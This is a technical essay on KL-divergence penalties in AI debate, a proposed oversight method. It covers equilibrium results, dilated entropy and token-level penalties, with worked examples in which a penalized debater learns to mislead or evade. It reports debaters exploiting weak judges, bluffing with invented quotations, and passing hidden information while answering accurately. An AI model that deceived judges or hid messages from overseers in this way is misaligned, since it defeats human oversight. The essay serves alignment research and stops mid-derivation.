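# Per-decision and whole-sequence KL penalties in multi-turn games and long AI debates

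## Debate as a multi-turn game and the KL penalty at a single decision

AI debate is a proposed way of supervising AI systems on questions that people cannot easily check. Two language models argue about a question, a judge (a person, or a weaker model standing in for one) decides who argued better, and reinforcement learning rewards the winner. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) introduced the idea. In its simplest version, both agents see the question and state an answer, then take turns making short statements up to a limit. The judge then reads the exchange and picks a winner. The game is zero-sum, so one agent's win is the other's loss. Both agents can run on the same weights, so that a single model improves through self-play, by arguing against itself.

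The debaters usually start as a language model that already behaves reasonably well, and reinforcement learning can make that behavior worse. A common precaution in fine-tuning language models is to subtract from the reward a penalty for drifting away from a fixed reference model. The penalty is proportional to the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. If the reference model is mostly honest, the penalty discourages learning to mislead. For a model that makes a single decision, a few lines of algebra give the penalty's effect. A debate has several turns and an opponent who responds, so it matters a good deal which distribution the penalty applies to.

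### Why honest play might win

The original proposal rests on the claim that in this game it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. Suppose the question is where to go on vacation. Bob recommends Bali, Alice objects that the passport won't arrive in time, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes two weeks, which gives the judge a claim she can settle. Irving and colleagues hoped that, if lying is harder, both agents tell the truth as convincingly as they can in every Nash equilibrium (a pair of strategies that neither player can improve on alone). They treated the claim as an empirical question and ran a small test in which two search programs took turns revealing pixels of a handwritten digit to a classifier, one arguing for the right label and the other for a wrong one. With six pixels, the classifier's accuracy was 59.4% when the pixels were chosen at random and 88.9% when the programs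 chose them.

The proposal's first theoretical results assumed debaters with unlimited computing power. Without that assumption, a dishonest debater can make a false argument whose error neither side can locate. Suppose Alice claims that a large number is prime when it is really the product of two secret primes. She splits the possible factors into ranges and asserts that none of the ranges contains one. Both debaters can learn from a quick primality test that she is wrong somewhere, but finding the range means factoring the number, which neither can do. Barnes described this "obfuscated arguments" problem in 2020. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) designed protocols in which the honest side needs only a polynomial number of steps, but the debaters must write out the full argument.

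*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) keeps the shortcut of following only one branch of the argument but changes what Bob does. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into subclaims, and Bob, the estimator, only has to assign them probabilities. Alice then picks a subclaim where she thinks Bob's probability is off and says whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that subclaim. If she has hidden a flaw so well that she can't find it either, she can't reliably fault Bob's probabilities, so she gains very little from obfuscation.

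The proven guarantee requires two conditions. Alice must have a strategy available that answers every subquestion correctly, and the breakdown into subquestions must be stable, meaning that if each subanswer is wrong with probability at most δ, the conclusion flips with probability at most *s*·δ, for some modest constant *s*. (When two thirds of studies support a drug and the majority decides, *s* is 4.) If both conditions hold on nearly all questions, Alice correctly answers a fraction greater than 1 − 5ε of them in every approximate Stackelberg equilibrium in which she leads, committing to a strategy before Bob responds. The July 2026 version of the paper corrects an earlier definition of stability under which the main theorem failed.

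The approximation must be very close. The tolerance is ε/*s*^(*d*+1), where *d* is the depth of the debate. With *s* = 4, *d* = 5 and ε = 0.01, each player's payoff must be within about 0.0000024 of its best possible value, on a scale from −1 to 1.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer protocol with a stronger result for the same class of problems. Bob either shows that Alice's breakdown is too sensitive to small errors or picks a subclaim to pursue. If Alice says that two thirds of the papers in a field support a claim when at most half do, she must be misreporting at least a sixth of all the papers, so Bob can catch a false one with probability at least 1/4 by sampling from the two thirds. That chance shrinks with each level of depth, so the protocol has to run many times. But honest and correct play is a dominant strategy for both debaters, and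 this holds for each question, whereas the earlier soundness guarantee held only on average.

These theorems are about protocols, and they matter only if training ends somewhere near the equilibrium. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) list what a developer would have to show before relying on debate. Training must have reached an approximate global equilibrium, meaning one over whole policies (model weights) rather than over moves in one debate. The game must reward correctness at that equilibrium, the error rate must not drift in deployment, and the setting must tolerate the errors that remain. To support these claims, they assume that debaters do not avoid exploring strategies that would win, that obfuscated arguments give no advantage, that the judges' input is good enough, and that the stability condition holds. They say that nobody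 can make a strong argument of this kind yet.

The assumption about judges is the shakiest in current experiments. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model to debate mathematics problems before a weaker, frozen judge. Alice gives a solution, Bob critiques it, and in some runs Alice rebuts. Alice earns the fraction r of the judge's votes that she wins, and Bob earns 1 − r. Debate kept the judge's verdicts accurate for much longer than training without an opponent did, but only with a word limit on critiques. Without one, Bob won on almost all prompts by writing at length, and the team thinks debate training probably leads to exploiting the judge by default. When they weakened the judge further, Bob began to bluff, inventing quotations and claiming that Alice had misread the question. *Humans Correct Their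 Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) cites other work in which debaters trained against a weaker judge learned to hack it, and a separate analysis showing how systematic judge errors could let dishonest debaters win.

When the judge is good and the protocol is sound, the payoffs favour honesty. When the judge errs, the payoffs reward some misleading move, and a KL penalty for departing from an honest reference policy is one of the few things that discourage it.

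### A three-turn debate as a game

In game theory, a debate is an extensive-form game, which can be drawn as a tree where each node is a point at which a player must act and each branch is a possible action. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) describes oversight protocols this way, with messages as the branches and the judge's verdict at each leaf.

In a small example debate with invented numbers, Alice opens with an honest or misleading answer, and Bob accepts or challenges it. If he accepts, the judge decides at once. If he challenges, Alice replies candidly or evasively, and then the judge decides. The payoff is Alice's chance of winning.

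An information set is everything a player knows when it must choose. Alice has three: the start, the point after an honest opening and a challenge, and the point after a misleading opening and a challenge. Bob has two, one for each opening.

A plan fixes one reply to every situation that the player's own earlier choices leave possible. "Open misleadingly, and if challenged, evade" is a plan. It doesn't need to cover the reply to a challenge after an honest opening, because Alice never reaches that situation. She therefore has four plans, whereas she would have eight if each had to specify a choice at all three information sets. The number of plans grows quickly with the size of the game. Ling, Fang and Kolter (2018), in *What Game Are We Playing?*, note that one-card poker already has 2^26 pure strategies per player.

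A behaviour strategy is far more compact. It gives a probability distribution over actions at each information set, which is what a language model supplies. Suppose Alice opens misleadingly with probability 0.1, and Bob challenges a misleading opening with probability 0.2. Then Alice has to defend a misleading opening in 2% of debates. This 2% is the product of two probabilities. Alice's own reach, x = 0.1, is the probability that her earlier choices lead to the information set. The opponent reach, y = 0.2, is the probability that Bob's choices (and chance, if the game has any) lead there.

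The split into x and y requires perfect recall. *Solving Imperfect Information Games Using Decomposition* (2013) defines a player with perfect recall as one that remembers all its own actions and everything it observed before them. *Teaching an Old Dynamics New Tricks* (2026) gives the resulting factorization, in which the probability of reaching an information set equals the player's own reach times the opponent's reach.

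Now suppose that, once challenged on a misleading opening, Alice wins 60% of the time if she evades and 30% if she is candid. These are conditional values, the expected payoffs given that play has reached this point, and evading is worth 0.3 more. Multiplying them by the opponent reach of 0.2 gives the counterfactual values, 0.12 and 0.06. Evading still ranks higher, but its advantage looks five times smaller, at 0.06, because Bob seldom challenges.

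Many algorithms for solving poker-like games use counterfactual values, while reinforcement learning normally uses values conditional on reaching the state, a contrast drawn in *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021). The reason is partly practical. *A Policy-Gradient Approach to Solving Imperfect-Information Games with Best-Iterate Convergence* (2024) points out that a sampled playthrough already includes both players' chances of reaching a point, so ordinary rollouts do not directly give the counterfactual value. When a training run averages Alice's wins over the debates in which Bob challenged her, it estimates the conditional value and finds a gap of 0.3.

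### When a debater can't see everything

If the debaters speak in turn and everything they say is public, an information set is the transcript so far. The game then has perfect information, because the next speaker knows which node of the tree the debate has reached.

Irving and colleagues suggest having the agents make simultaneous statements to remove any advantage in going first. At each step, both agents write a statement having seen only the earlier steps. This makes debate a game of imperfect information. Bob has a single information set covering everything Alice might be writing at that step, and his best strategy may have to be random.

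Private reasoning can also prevent information sets from being transcript prefixes. In Kenton and colleagues' experiments, each debater reasons in a hidden chain of thought before it writes, and neither the opponent nor the judge sees that reasoning. If the system discards the reasoning after each message, nothing private carries over to the next turn. One can then treat each turn as a random draw of a visible message, and information sets are transcript prefixes again. If a debater keeps its reasoning, its information set is the transcript plus that reasoning, and the opponent cannot distinguish between several possible histories.

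In a looser sense, any real debate has hidden information, because a model with limited computing power can't work out what its opponent knows, even from a complete transcript. Irving and colleagues proposed letting each agent read the other's internal activations from earlier steps. They thought this would make deliberate lies trivial to discover, though not necessarily to refute.

### The penalty at one decision

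Take one information set by itself. Let ρ be the reference policy, the fixed and mostly honest model, and π the policy under training. The KL divergence of π from ρ is

KL(π‖ρ) = Σ π(a) ln( π(a) / ρ(a) ),

summed over the available actions a. It is zero when the two policies agree and positive otherwise, and it is infinite if π ever does something to which ρ gives no probability at all. With the natural logarithm the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. (Papers that use base-two logarithms, such as the one by Holland and colleagues, give their information measures in bits.) A policy that always takes an action the reference takes one time in a hundred has a divergence of ln 100, or 4.6 nats.

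Write Q(a) for the conditional value of action a, and let the temperature τ be the price, in reward, of one nat. The penalized player maximizes

Σ π(a) Q(a) − τ KL(π‖ρ).

To solve this, add a multiplier λ for the constraint that the probabilities sum to one, and set the derivative with respect to each π(a) to zero:

Q(a) − τ ln( π(a) / ρ(a) ) − τ − λ = 0.

The terms τ and λ are the same for every action, so they only affect the normalization. What remains is

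π*(a) = ρ(a) exp( Q(a)/τ ) / Z, where Z = Σ ρ(b) exp( Q(b)/τ ).

The optimal policy π* is the reference policy reweighted exponentially towards actions with higher payoffs. It is the only optimum, because the objective equals τ ln Z − τ KL(π‖π*) and the second term vanishes only when π equals π*. With a uniform reference and τ = 1, this becomes the logit rule that Ling and colleagues use for players who make mistakes, but less often when a mistake would lower their payoff more.

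With two actions, the odds of lying under π* are the odds under ρ multiplied by exp(gain/τ), where the gain is the payoff from lying minus the payoff from the other action.

Suppose the reference lies 1% of the time, lying raises the chance of winning by 0.3, and τ = 0.05. Training then multiplies the odds of lying by exp(gain/τ) = exp(6), or about 403, which raises them from 1:99 to roughly 4:1. The trained debater lies about 80% of the time, even though the KL penalty was on throughout training.

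When the policy lies 80% of the time, the KL divergence is 3.2 nats. The penalty is 0.16 and the expected gain from lying is 0.24, for a net gain of 0.08. The policy stops at 80% because lying every time would raise the gain to 0.3 but the penalty to 0.23, for a slightly lower net gain of 0.07.

How much honesty remains depends on both the temperature and the reference policy. The table gives the probability of a lie that gains 0.3, calculated from the formula rather than measured in an actual model.

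| Reference lies | τ = 0.02 | τ = 0.05 | τ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | over 99.9% | 80% | 17% |
| 1 in 1,000 | over 99.9% | 29% | 2.0% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99.7% | 3.9% | 0.2% |

The gain is in an exponent, while the reference's honesty is only a multiplicative factor, so at τ = 0.02, making the reference a hundred times more honest barely helps.

The KL penalty also limits where the equilibrium theorems apply. In the worked case, the debater gives up about 0.06 of reward relative to its best unpenalized choice, roughly twenty thousand times the tolerance computed earlier for a prover-estimator debate of depth five. The comparison is rough because the scales and the games differ, but a penalty of ordinary size clearly takes play outside the range those theorems cover. The proof that honest play is an equilibrium therefore doesn't establish that a penalized debater will be honest,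 which depends on the combined effect of the reference policy and the payoffs.

### Honest according to whom

The formula measures a choice only against how often the reference ρ makes it, and has no term for truth. In the analysis of the penalty, "honest play" therefore has to mean playing as ρ does, and a departure is any choice made more often than ρ makes it. Buhl and colleagues instead define honesty as giving correct answers, so a debater can be honest by either definition without being honest by the other.

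The penalty sometimes discourages good behaviour. If the reference produces a decisive, true argument only one time in a hundred, using it every time adds 4.6 nats of KL divergence, the same as for an equally rare lie. An honest reference also doesn't determine which true things a debater should say. Holland and colleagues show that a debater can report accurately enough to win while choosing among acceptable reports to pass on information unrelated to the question.

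At other points the reference may itself be dishonest, most likely after something has already gone wrong. Irving and colleagues noted an advantage in using a fresh agent for each step, because the seventh Alice has no motive to defend a lie told by the second. The ordinary two-player game lacks this advantage, and a reference model may well have learned to stand by what it said earlier. Suppose that, after a misleading opening and a challenge, ρ evades 90% of the time and otherwise admits the opening was misleading. If Alice always admits it, her KL divergence from ρ at that decision is ln 10, or 2.3 nats.

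The KL penalty for conceding also depends on when the developers take the snapshot used as the reference. Kenton and colleagues saw the critic concede often early in training and rarely later on, even under a prompt telling it to confirm correct solutions. Conceding would therefore incur a smaller KL penalty against a reference frozen early than against one frozen late.

### What to charge for

A single decision has only one distribution to penalize. In the three-turn debate, Alice has three decision points, and a KL penalty can be applied in three ways. The first penalizes her whole strategy, using the KL divergence between distributions over her four plans; game solvers get the same effect with dilated entropy. The second penalizes the transcript that the players actually produce, which is roughly what happens when a language-model trainer adds up a KL penalty token by token. The third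 gives each decision its own penalty, which is traded off against the payoff at that decision, ignoring later penalties.

For a speaker with no opponent, the strategy penalty and the transcript penalty are equal by the chain rule for KL divergence. In a debate they can differ, because the transcript penalty also depends on how likely Bob's replies are. Suppose Alice diverges from the reference policy by one nat at the point where she must defend a misleading opening. This adds 0.1 nats to the strategy penalty, because her own choices lead to that point with probability 0.1. It adds 0.02 nats to the transcript penalty, because Bob challenges such openings only a fifth of the time. The per-decision penalty counts the full nat.

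## Penalizing the whole strategy: dilated entropy and the sequence form

Computing the strategy penalty by listing every plan is infeasible in a realistic debate. Suppose Alice speaks five times, choosing between two statements each time, and Bob has two possible replies between her turns. Each of Alice's plans must cover 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 31 situations, so she has 2^31 plans, about two billion, in a debate far smaller than any real one. But the penalty equals a weighted sum of the KL divergences at individual information sets, which is easy to handle once we write strategies in a different form.

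### Strategies as sequence probabilities

The sequence form, which von Stengel described in 1996, gives each sequence of a player's own actions the probability that the player would choose all of them if the opponent's moves and chance allowed it. In the three-turn debate, Alice opens misleadingly with probability 0.1. If she would evade 80% of the time when challenged on it, the sequence "mislead, then evade" has probability 0.08 and "mislead, then be candid" has probability 0.02. Neither number is multiplied by Bob's 20% chance of challenging her.

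The numbers for the openings must sum to one, and at each later information set the numbers for the continuations must sum to the probability of the sequence that leads there (here 0.08 + 0.02 = 0.1). Dividing each continuation's number by that probability gives back the behaviour strategy, so 0.08/0.1 gives the 80% chance of evading. Like the factorization into own reach and opponent reach, this works only with perfect recall, because each information set must have a single sequence of the player's own actions leading to it.

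The number of sequences grows with the size of the game tree, whereas the number of plans can grow exponentially. In the five-turn debate, Alice has 341 information sets and therefore 682 sequences, but two billion plans. For one-card poker with *n* cards, Ling and colleagues count 2^(2*n*) plans per player but a sequence-form vector of length only 4*n*, so a 13-card deck gives 2^26 plans and a vector of 52 numbers.

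Payoffs also become simpler. If Bob's strategy is fixed, Alice's expected payoff is a sum over the ways the debate can end, where each term is her sequence probability times Bob's reach times her chance of winning there. She controls only the first factor, so her expected payoff is linear in the sequence probabilities. In a behaviour strategy, it contains products of her own choice probabilities, because evading more often matters more if she also misleads more often. Once both players use the sequence form, finding a Nash equilibrium of a zero-sum game means finding a saddle point of a bilinear function over two convex sets. Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues (2022) start from this formulation in *The Power of Regularization in Solving Extensive-Form Games*.

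### From plans to single decisions

A behaviour strategy π gives a distribution over plans. Start at the top of the tree, draw an action from π at each information set, and fill in only the situations that the earlier draws leave possible. A plan *p* that takes action *p*(*h*) at information set *h* then has probability

P_π(*p*) = Π π( *p*(*h*) | *h* ),

where the product runs over the information sets that *p* covers. The reference gives a distribution P_ρ in the same way. The logarithm of the ratio between them is a sum with one term per covered information set:

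ln( P_π(*p*) / P_ρ(*p*) ) = Σ ln( π(*p*(*h*)|*h*) / ρ(*p*(*h*)|*h*) ).

The KL divergence is the average of this quantity over plans drawn from P_π. Consider the contribution of one information set *h*. A plan covers *h* only if it contains all the earlier choices that lead there, which happens with probability *x*(*h*), Alice's own reach. Among the plans that do cover *h*, the reply follows π(·|*h*), so the average log ratio there is the local KL divergence. Adding up the contributions gives

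KL( P_π ‖ P_ρ ) = Σ *x*(*h*) KL( π(·|*h*) ‖ ρ(·|*h*) ), summed over all of Alice's information sets.

Opponent reach is missing from the formula because a plan includes a reply to Bob's challenge whether or not he ever makes it.

The three-turn debate is small enough to check by hand. Suppose the reference misleads 1% of the time and, if challenged on that, evades half the time. Alice misleads 10% of the time and, if challenged, evades 80% of the time. After an honest opening, she follows the reference. The local KL divergence is 0.1445 nats at the opening and 0.1927 nats at the challenged misleading opening. With weights of 1 and 0.1, their sum is 0.164 nats. Summing directly over the four plans gives the same total.

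Different distributions over plans can produce the same behaviour. Suppose Bob has two ways of challenging a misleading opening, and the reference evades each with probability one half, independently. Another player flips a single coin in advance and either evades both or is candid in both. Only one challenge happens in a debate, so nobody could tell the two players apart from transcripts, yet the second player's distribution over plans has a KL divergence of ln 2, or 0.69 nats, from the reference's. The formula above gives the divergence when the choices are drawn independently, which is the smallest possible for any given behaviour. A player penalized for divergence gains nothing from correlating its choices and will avoid doing so.

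### Dilated entropy with a reference

Game solvers had this kind of penalty well before anyone trained debaters. Hoda and colleagues introduced dilated regularizers in 2010. One takes a convex function of the action probabilities at each information set, multiplies it by own reach and perhaps by a fixed weight, and adds up the results. If the local function is negative entropy, Σ π ln π, the result is dilated entropy. (Solvers have often used weights that vary through the tree, but with the plan-level KL every weight is one.)

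Expanding the logarithm in the plan-level KL shows how the two are related:

Σ *x*(*h*) KL(π‖ρ) = Σ *x*(*h*) Σ π(*a*|*h*) ln π(*a*|*h*) − Σ *x*(*h*) Σ π(*a*|*h*) ln ρ(*a*|*h*).

The first part is weight-one dilated entropy. In the second part, *x*(*h*)π(*a*|*h*) is the probability of the sequence that ends in *a*, so this part is linear. An honest reference therefore has the same effect as adding τ ln ρ(*a*|*h*) to the payoff of each action. This term is a large negative number for statements that are very unlikely under the reference. Adding a linear term doesn't affect convexity, so the version with a reference is convex, just as plain dilated entropy is. Bai, Jin and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Phi-Regret Minimization in Extensive-Form Games via Online Mirror Descent*, use the same dilated KL, with the player's previous strategy in place of ρ.

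Dilated entropy is convex because each of its terms has the form *v* ln(*v*/*u*), where *v* is the probability of a sequence and *u* is the probability of the sequence before it, and this function is jointly convex in *v* and *u*. The sum is strictly convex because two different strategies, compared from the root of the tree down, must first differ at some information set that both reach with the same positive probability, and the local entropy there is strictly convex.

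This is enough to guarantee that the regularized zero-sum game has exactly one equilibrium, as long as both players are penalized and the references give every action some probability. Suppose there were two equilibria. In a zero-sum game, any equilibrium strategy of Alice's forms an equilibrium with any of Bob's, so Alice's two strategies would both be best replies to the same strategy of Bob's. But her objective is strictly concave, so she has only one best reply, and her two strategies must be the same. Unpenalized debates have no such guarantee. Ling and colleagues used the regularized game partly because Nash equilibria need not be unique and can jump when the payoffs change slightly.

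### Working backwards through the debate

Strict convexity guarantees that Alice has only one best reply to a fixed Bob, and a single pass from the end of the debate to the start finds it. At Alice's last decision on a path, her own reach multiplies both the payoff and the penalty, so it doesn't affect the best choice. This is the one-decision problem of the previous section with counterfactual values in place of conditional ones, and its optimal value is τ ln Z. At her previous decision, the pass includes that value in the payoff of the action that leads to the last decision.

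Let *w*(*h*,*a*) be the counterfactual value from debates that end after action *a* without Alice speaking again. Let *h′* run over the information sets where she might speak next, one for each of Bob's possible replies. Her soft value at *h*, meaning what the position is worth after she has paid the remaining penalties, is

V(*h*) = τ ln Σ ρ(*a*|*h*) exp( [ *w*(*h*,*a*) + Σ V(*h′*) ] / τ ),

with the outer sum over her actions. Her strategy multiplies ρ(*a*|*h*) by the same exponential and normalizes. The function τ ln Σ ρ exp(·/τ) is a soft maximum. It lies near the best action's value when τ is small and near the reference's average when τ is large.

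The inner sum adds the values for all of Bob's possible replies, even though he will give only one, because counterfactual values already include the probability of each reply. Averaging over the replies, as one would in an ordinary decision process, would count that probability twice. Bai and colleagues write the recursion in this form for a uniform starting strategy, with Bob's probabilities inside the losses.

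Suppose, with invented numbers, that Bob responds to a misleading opening by demanding a source 10% of the time, offering a counterexample 10% of the time and accepting it otherwise. After either challenge, Alice wins 60% of the time if she evades and 30% if she is candid, and the reference does each half the time. The counterfactual values at each challenge are therefore 0.06 for evading and 0.03 for being candid. With τ = 0.05, the soft value of each challenge is 0.0472, for a total of 0.0944. This is slightly more than the 0.09 she would earn by copying the reference, but well below the 0.12 she would earn, before penalties, by always evading.

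If she wins half of the accepted debates, they contribute 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, which brings the value of the misleading opening to 0.4944. If the honest opening is never challenged and has a value of 0.45, the difference of 0.0444 multiplies the odds of misleading by exp(0.0444/0.05), or about 2.4. So if the reference misleads 1% of the time, the debater misleads 2.4% of the time.

In this example, Alice evades 65% of the time when challenged. If Bob had a single kind of challenge, which he used 20% of the time, she would evade 77% of the time for the same payoffs. Splitting the challenge in two adds a second decision at which she is penalized for departing from the reference, without giving her any extra chance of winning. This is one consequence of leaving opponent reach out of the penalty. The effect is awkward for debates in natural language, because Bob can phrase the same objection in thousands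 of ways. The plan-level penalty depends on whether each phrasing counts as its own information set, which is a modelling choice.

All of this assumes Bob's strategy is fixed. In equilibrium, his strategy satisfies the same kind of recursion. Each player's values depend on the other's strategy, so a solver has to update both repeatedly.

### A noisy choice among plans

Economics offers another description of the regularized game, called a quantal response equilibrium. Each player responds to the other's play by the logit rule (the one-decision formula with a uniform reference), as if it had added random noise to every option's payoff and then picked the option with the largest total. The options in a one-shot game are the actions, but in a debate one has to decide what counts as an option.

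Ling and colleagues proved that weight-one dilated entropy corresponds to treating whole plans as the options. Their Theorem 1 concerns the reduced normal form, an enormous table with one row for each of Alice's plans and one column for each of Bob's. Each sequence of actions has the same probability in the table's quantal response equilibrium as in the solution of the small sequence-form problem. They wanted to infer a game's unknown payoffs from observed play, and they needed a solver that didn't require writing out the table. They fixed the temperature at 1.

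The proof collapses the tree from the bottom, starting with an action after which the player has only final decisions left. Alice's misleading opening is an example, since she may then have to answer a demand for a source or a counterexample. The first step replaces these two separate decisions with one choice among the four combinations of replies. The best distribution over combinations makes the two replies independent, because independence gives the largest joint entropy for given probabilities of each reply. The joint entropy is then the sum of the separate entropies, so the replacement doesn't change the optimum.

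The second step merges this combined choice into the opening. Let *u* be the probability of reaching the opening decision, *v* the probability of the misleading opening, and *c* the probability of that opening with one particular combination of replies. The entropy terms are

*v* ln(*v*/*u*) + Σ *c* ln(*c*/*v*).

The *c*'s sum to *v*, so the terms with ln *v* cancel, leaving Σ *c* ln(*c*/*u*). This is the term for a single decision at which Alice chooses among combined actions such as "mislead, evade the first challenge, be candid on the second". Each such merge removes an action that had further decisions below it, so after finitely many merges one decision remains, and its actions are the plans. The terms cancel only if both levels have the same weight, which is why the theorem is about equal weights.

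The same algebra works with a reference policy, because the reference only adds linear terms. The penalized debater chooses plan *p* with probability proportional to

P_ρ(*p*) exp( U(*p*)/τ ),

where U(*p*) is the plan's expected payoff against Bob. This is the one-decision formula from the previous section with plans in the place of actions. Under the strategy penalty, then, Alice plays as though she chose a whole plan before the debate began.

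The uniform version has a defect, which *Large Scale Learning of Agent Rationality in Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (Ling, Fang and Kolter, 2019) illustrates with a traveller who is indifferent between a car, a red bus and a blue bus. The logit rule gives each option a third, so painting half of the buses another colour raises the share of bus trips from a half to two thirds. The defect is worse with plans. Suppose an honest opening ends the debate at once, while a misleading one leads to either of two challenges, each with two possible replies. A plan includes a reply to each challenge that could arise, so there is one honest plan and there are four misleading ones. With equal payoffs, plain dilated entropy therefore makes Alice mislead 80% of the time, only because there are more misleading plans. A developer who borrowed the plain regularizer from a game solver and thought it was neutral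 could train this bias into a debater. An explicit reference policy removes the bias, since with equal payoffs the solution is ρ itself.

### Why solvers use equal weights

Running an algorithm on two billion plans sounds impossible, but Farina, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Kernelized Multiplicative Weights for 0/1-Polyhedral Games*, showed how to do it exactly. Multiplicative weights is a standard learning rule in which a player multiplies the weight of each option by exp(η × payoff) after every round, for some step size η, and then normalizes. The total weight of all plans is a sum of products, with a factor *b*(*h*,*a*) for each action in the plan, and it obeys a recursion:

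K(*h*) = Σ *b*(*h*,*a*) Π K(*h′*),

where the product runs over the information sets that may come next. One round therefore takes time proportional to the number of sequences. In the five-turn debate, that means 682 of them in place of two billion plans.

The logarithm of K follows the soft-maximum recursion above. Taking the logarithm turns the product over Bob's replies into a sum of soft values, which is another way to see why the recursion has a sum. Bai and colleagues proved that multiplicative weights over plans and mirror descent with weight-one dilated KL are the same algorithm, producing identical strategies in every round. Mirror descent here means that the player repeatedly improves its payoff, subject to a penalty for distance from its current strategy.

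The equal weights also make the method fast, at least in the worst case. The usual measure is regret, which is how much more the best fixed plan would have earned over T rounds than the player did. If both players' average regret is small in a zero-sum game, their average strategies are close to a Nash equilibrium. The regret bound for mirror descent depends on the ratio of the regularizer's diameter, the greatest divergence from the starting strategy, to its strong convexity, a lower limit on how sharply it curves. A smaller ratio gives a better bound.

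*On the Optimality of Dilated Entropy* (Fan, Kroer and Farina, 2024) compares this ratio for three regularizers. The first is a dilated entropy that Kroer and co-workers analysed, with weights that grow with the size of the tree below each decision. The second is dilated global entropy, from 2021, which improves on the first. The third is dilated entropy with every weight equal to 1. In the table, *D* is the depth of the tree, *S* the largest number of sequences that one plan can use, *A* the number of actions and *N* the number of plans. The last column applies the formulas to the five-turn debate (*D* = 5, *S* = 32 with the empty sequence, *A* = 2) and sets the unspecified constants to 1, so it shows only rough scale.

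| Regularizer | Ratio | Five-turn debate |
|---|---|---|
| Dilated entropy, growing weights | order of 2^*D* · *S*² · log *A* | 33,000 |
| Dilated global entropy | order of *S*² · log *A* | 1,000 |
| Weight-one dilated entropy | at most ln *N* | 21 |

The rows use different measures of distance between strategies, so the ratios aren't strictly comparable on their own. They can be compared through regret, because the payoff vectors have size at most 1 under each measure. The weight-one version has regret of at most √(2 T ln *N*), matching the bound Farina and co-workers had obtained with the kernel method.

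Fan and colleagues also proved that no algorithm can do much better. When payoffs are random, past rounds contain no useful information, but some plan will look good in hindsight by luck. Every algorithm therefore has an expected regret of at least the order of √(T *L* log *A*), where *L* is the largest number of endings that one plan leaves possible and *A* is now the smallest number of actions at any decision. In the five-turn debate, *L* is 16 and *L* ln *A* is about 11, compared with 21 for ln *N*. The upper and lower bounds differ by at most a constant factor when every decision has the same number of actions and Bob always has at least two replies. Otherwise they can differ by more, but only by logarithmic factors.

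"Optimal" here refers to how fast a solver learns in the worst case when it sees the full payoff vector after each round. It doesn't establish that own reach is the right weight for keeping a debater honest, because a penalty that helps a solver find equilibria quickly can still be too weak at the decisions where a lie matters most.

### Step size or objective

Mirror descent and the penalized objective use the same divergence for different purposes. In mirror descent, the penalty limits the size of each step by measuring distance from the player's current strategy, which changes after every round. In the penalized objective, the penalty measures distance from ρ, which never changes, and affects the strategy that learning ends at. In 2019, Ling and colleagues drew a related distinction between earlier work, which used dilated entropy to compute Nash equilibria faster, and their own, which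 used it to model how imperfect players behave. In their model, Nash play is the limit as the temperature goes to zero.

In the single-lie example from the previous section, the reference lies 1% of the time and lying gains 0.3. With a step size of 1, each round of mirror descent multiplies the odds of lying by exp(0.3), or 1.35. After 20 rounds the odds are 403 times their starting value and the debater lies 80% of the time, the same rate as under a fixed penalty with τ = 0.05. The penalized debater stays at 80%, but mirror descent keeps raising the rate, which is above 99.9% by round 40. No single round moves the policy by more than about 0.012 nats, even though the total divergence from the reference approaches 4.6 nats. Small per-update KL values in a training log are therefore weak evidence that a debater is still close to its honest starting point.

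The match at round 20 is an instance of a general result. When payoffs are fixed, stopping mirror descent after *n* rounds of step size η gives the same strategy as a penalty with τ = 1/(η*n*), including for whole plans. In self-play, Bob keeps learning, so the payoffs change between rounds and the equivalence fails. Early stopping might still help, but the algebra no longer determines which strategy the debater will have when training stops.

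Solvers sometimes put a regularizer in the objective only as a temporary aid. Plain mirror descent can fail to settle in a zero-sum game even when the average of its strategies converges, and with neural networks that average may be hard to represent. Liu and colleagues therefore add dilated regularizers to the payoffs. Left at a fixed strength, these would lead to the equilibrium of the regularized game, so the team weakens them during training and proves that the latest strategies approach an equilibrium of the original game. (Magnetic mirror descent, from Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning*, has both kinds of term and converges quickly to quantal response equilibria.)

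One measure of how far a fixed penalty moves the equilibrium is how much reward Alice could gain by switching, ignoring penalties. At the regularized solution she is already playing a best reply, so no switch can gain her more reward than it adds in penalties, which is at most τ times the largest possible divergence from ρ. If ρ were uniform over the plans of the five-turn debate, that divergence would be 31 ln 2, or 21.5 nats. With τ = 0.05 the bound is 1.07, more than the whole range of payoffs from 0 to 1, so it guarantees nothing. Someone solving the game would respond by lowering τ. A developer who relies on the penalty for honesty can't do that freely, because if the judge rewards some lie, a τ near zero brings back the equilibrium the penalty was meant to prevent.

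## Penalizing the played transcript: token-level KL and reward penalties in games

Most people who train language models with a KL penalty compute it from sampled exchanges, without using plans or sequence probabilities. For each token the model wrote, they divide its probability under the current model by its probability under the reference, take the logarithm, multiply by τ, and subtract the result from the reward. Over many debates, these deductions average out to τ times a KL divergence between distributions over transcripts. This divergence weights Alice's decisions differently than the strategy penalty does.

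### The chain rule with an opponent

Keep Bob's strategy σ fixed, and treat any chance moves as part of it. The probability of a transcript *z* is the product of the probabilities of all the choices in it. Let T_π be the distribution over transcripts when Alice plays π, and T_ρ the distribution when she plays ρ against the same Bob. His factors are the same in both, so they cancel from the ratio:

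ln( T_π(*z*) / T_ρ(*z*) ) = Σ ln( π(*a*|*h*) / ρ(*a*|*h*) ),

where the sum runs over Alice's own choices in *z*. The KL divergence is the average of this quantity over transcripts drawn from T_π. An information set *h* contributes only if the debate gets there, which happens with probability *x*(*h*)*y*(*h*), and in those debates the log ratio at *h* averages to the local KL divergence. Therefore

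KL( T_π ‖ T_ρ ) = Σ *x*(*h*) *y*(*h*) KL( π(·|*h*) ‖ ρ(·|*h*) ).

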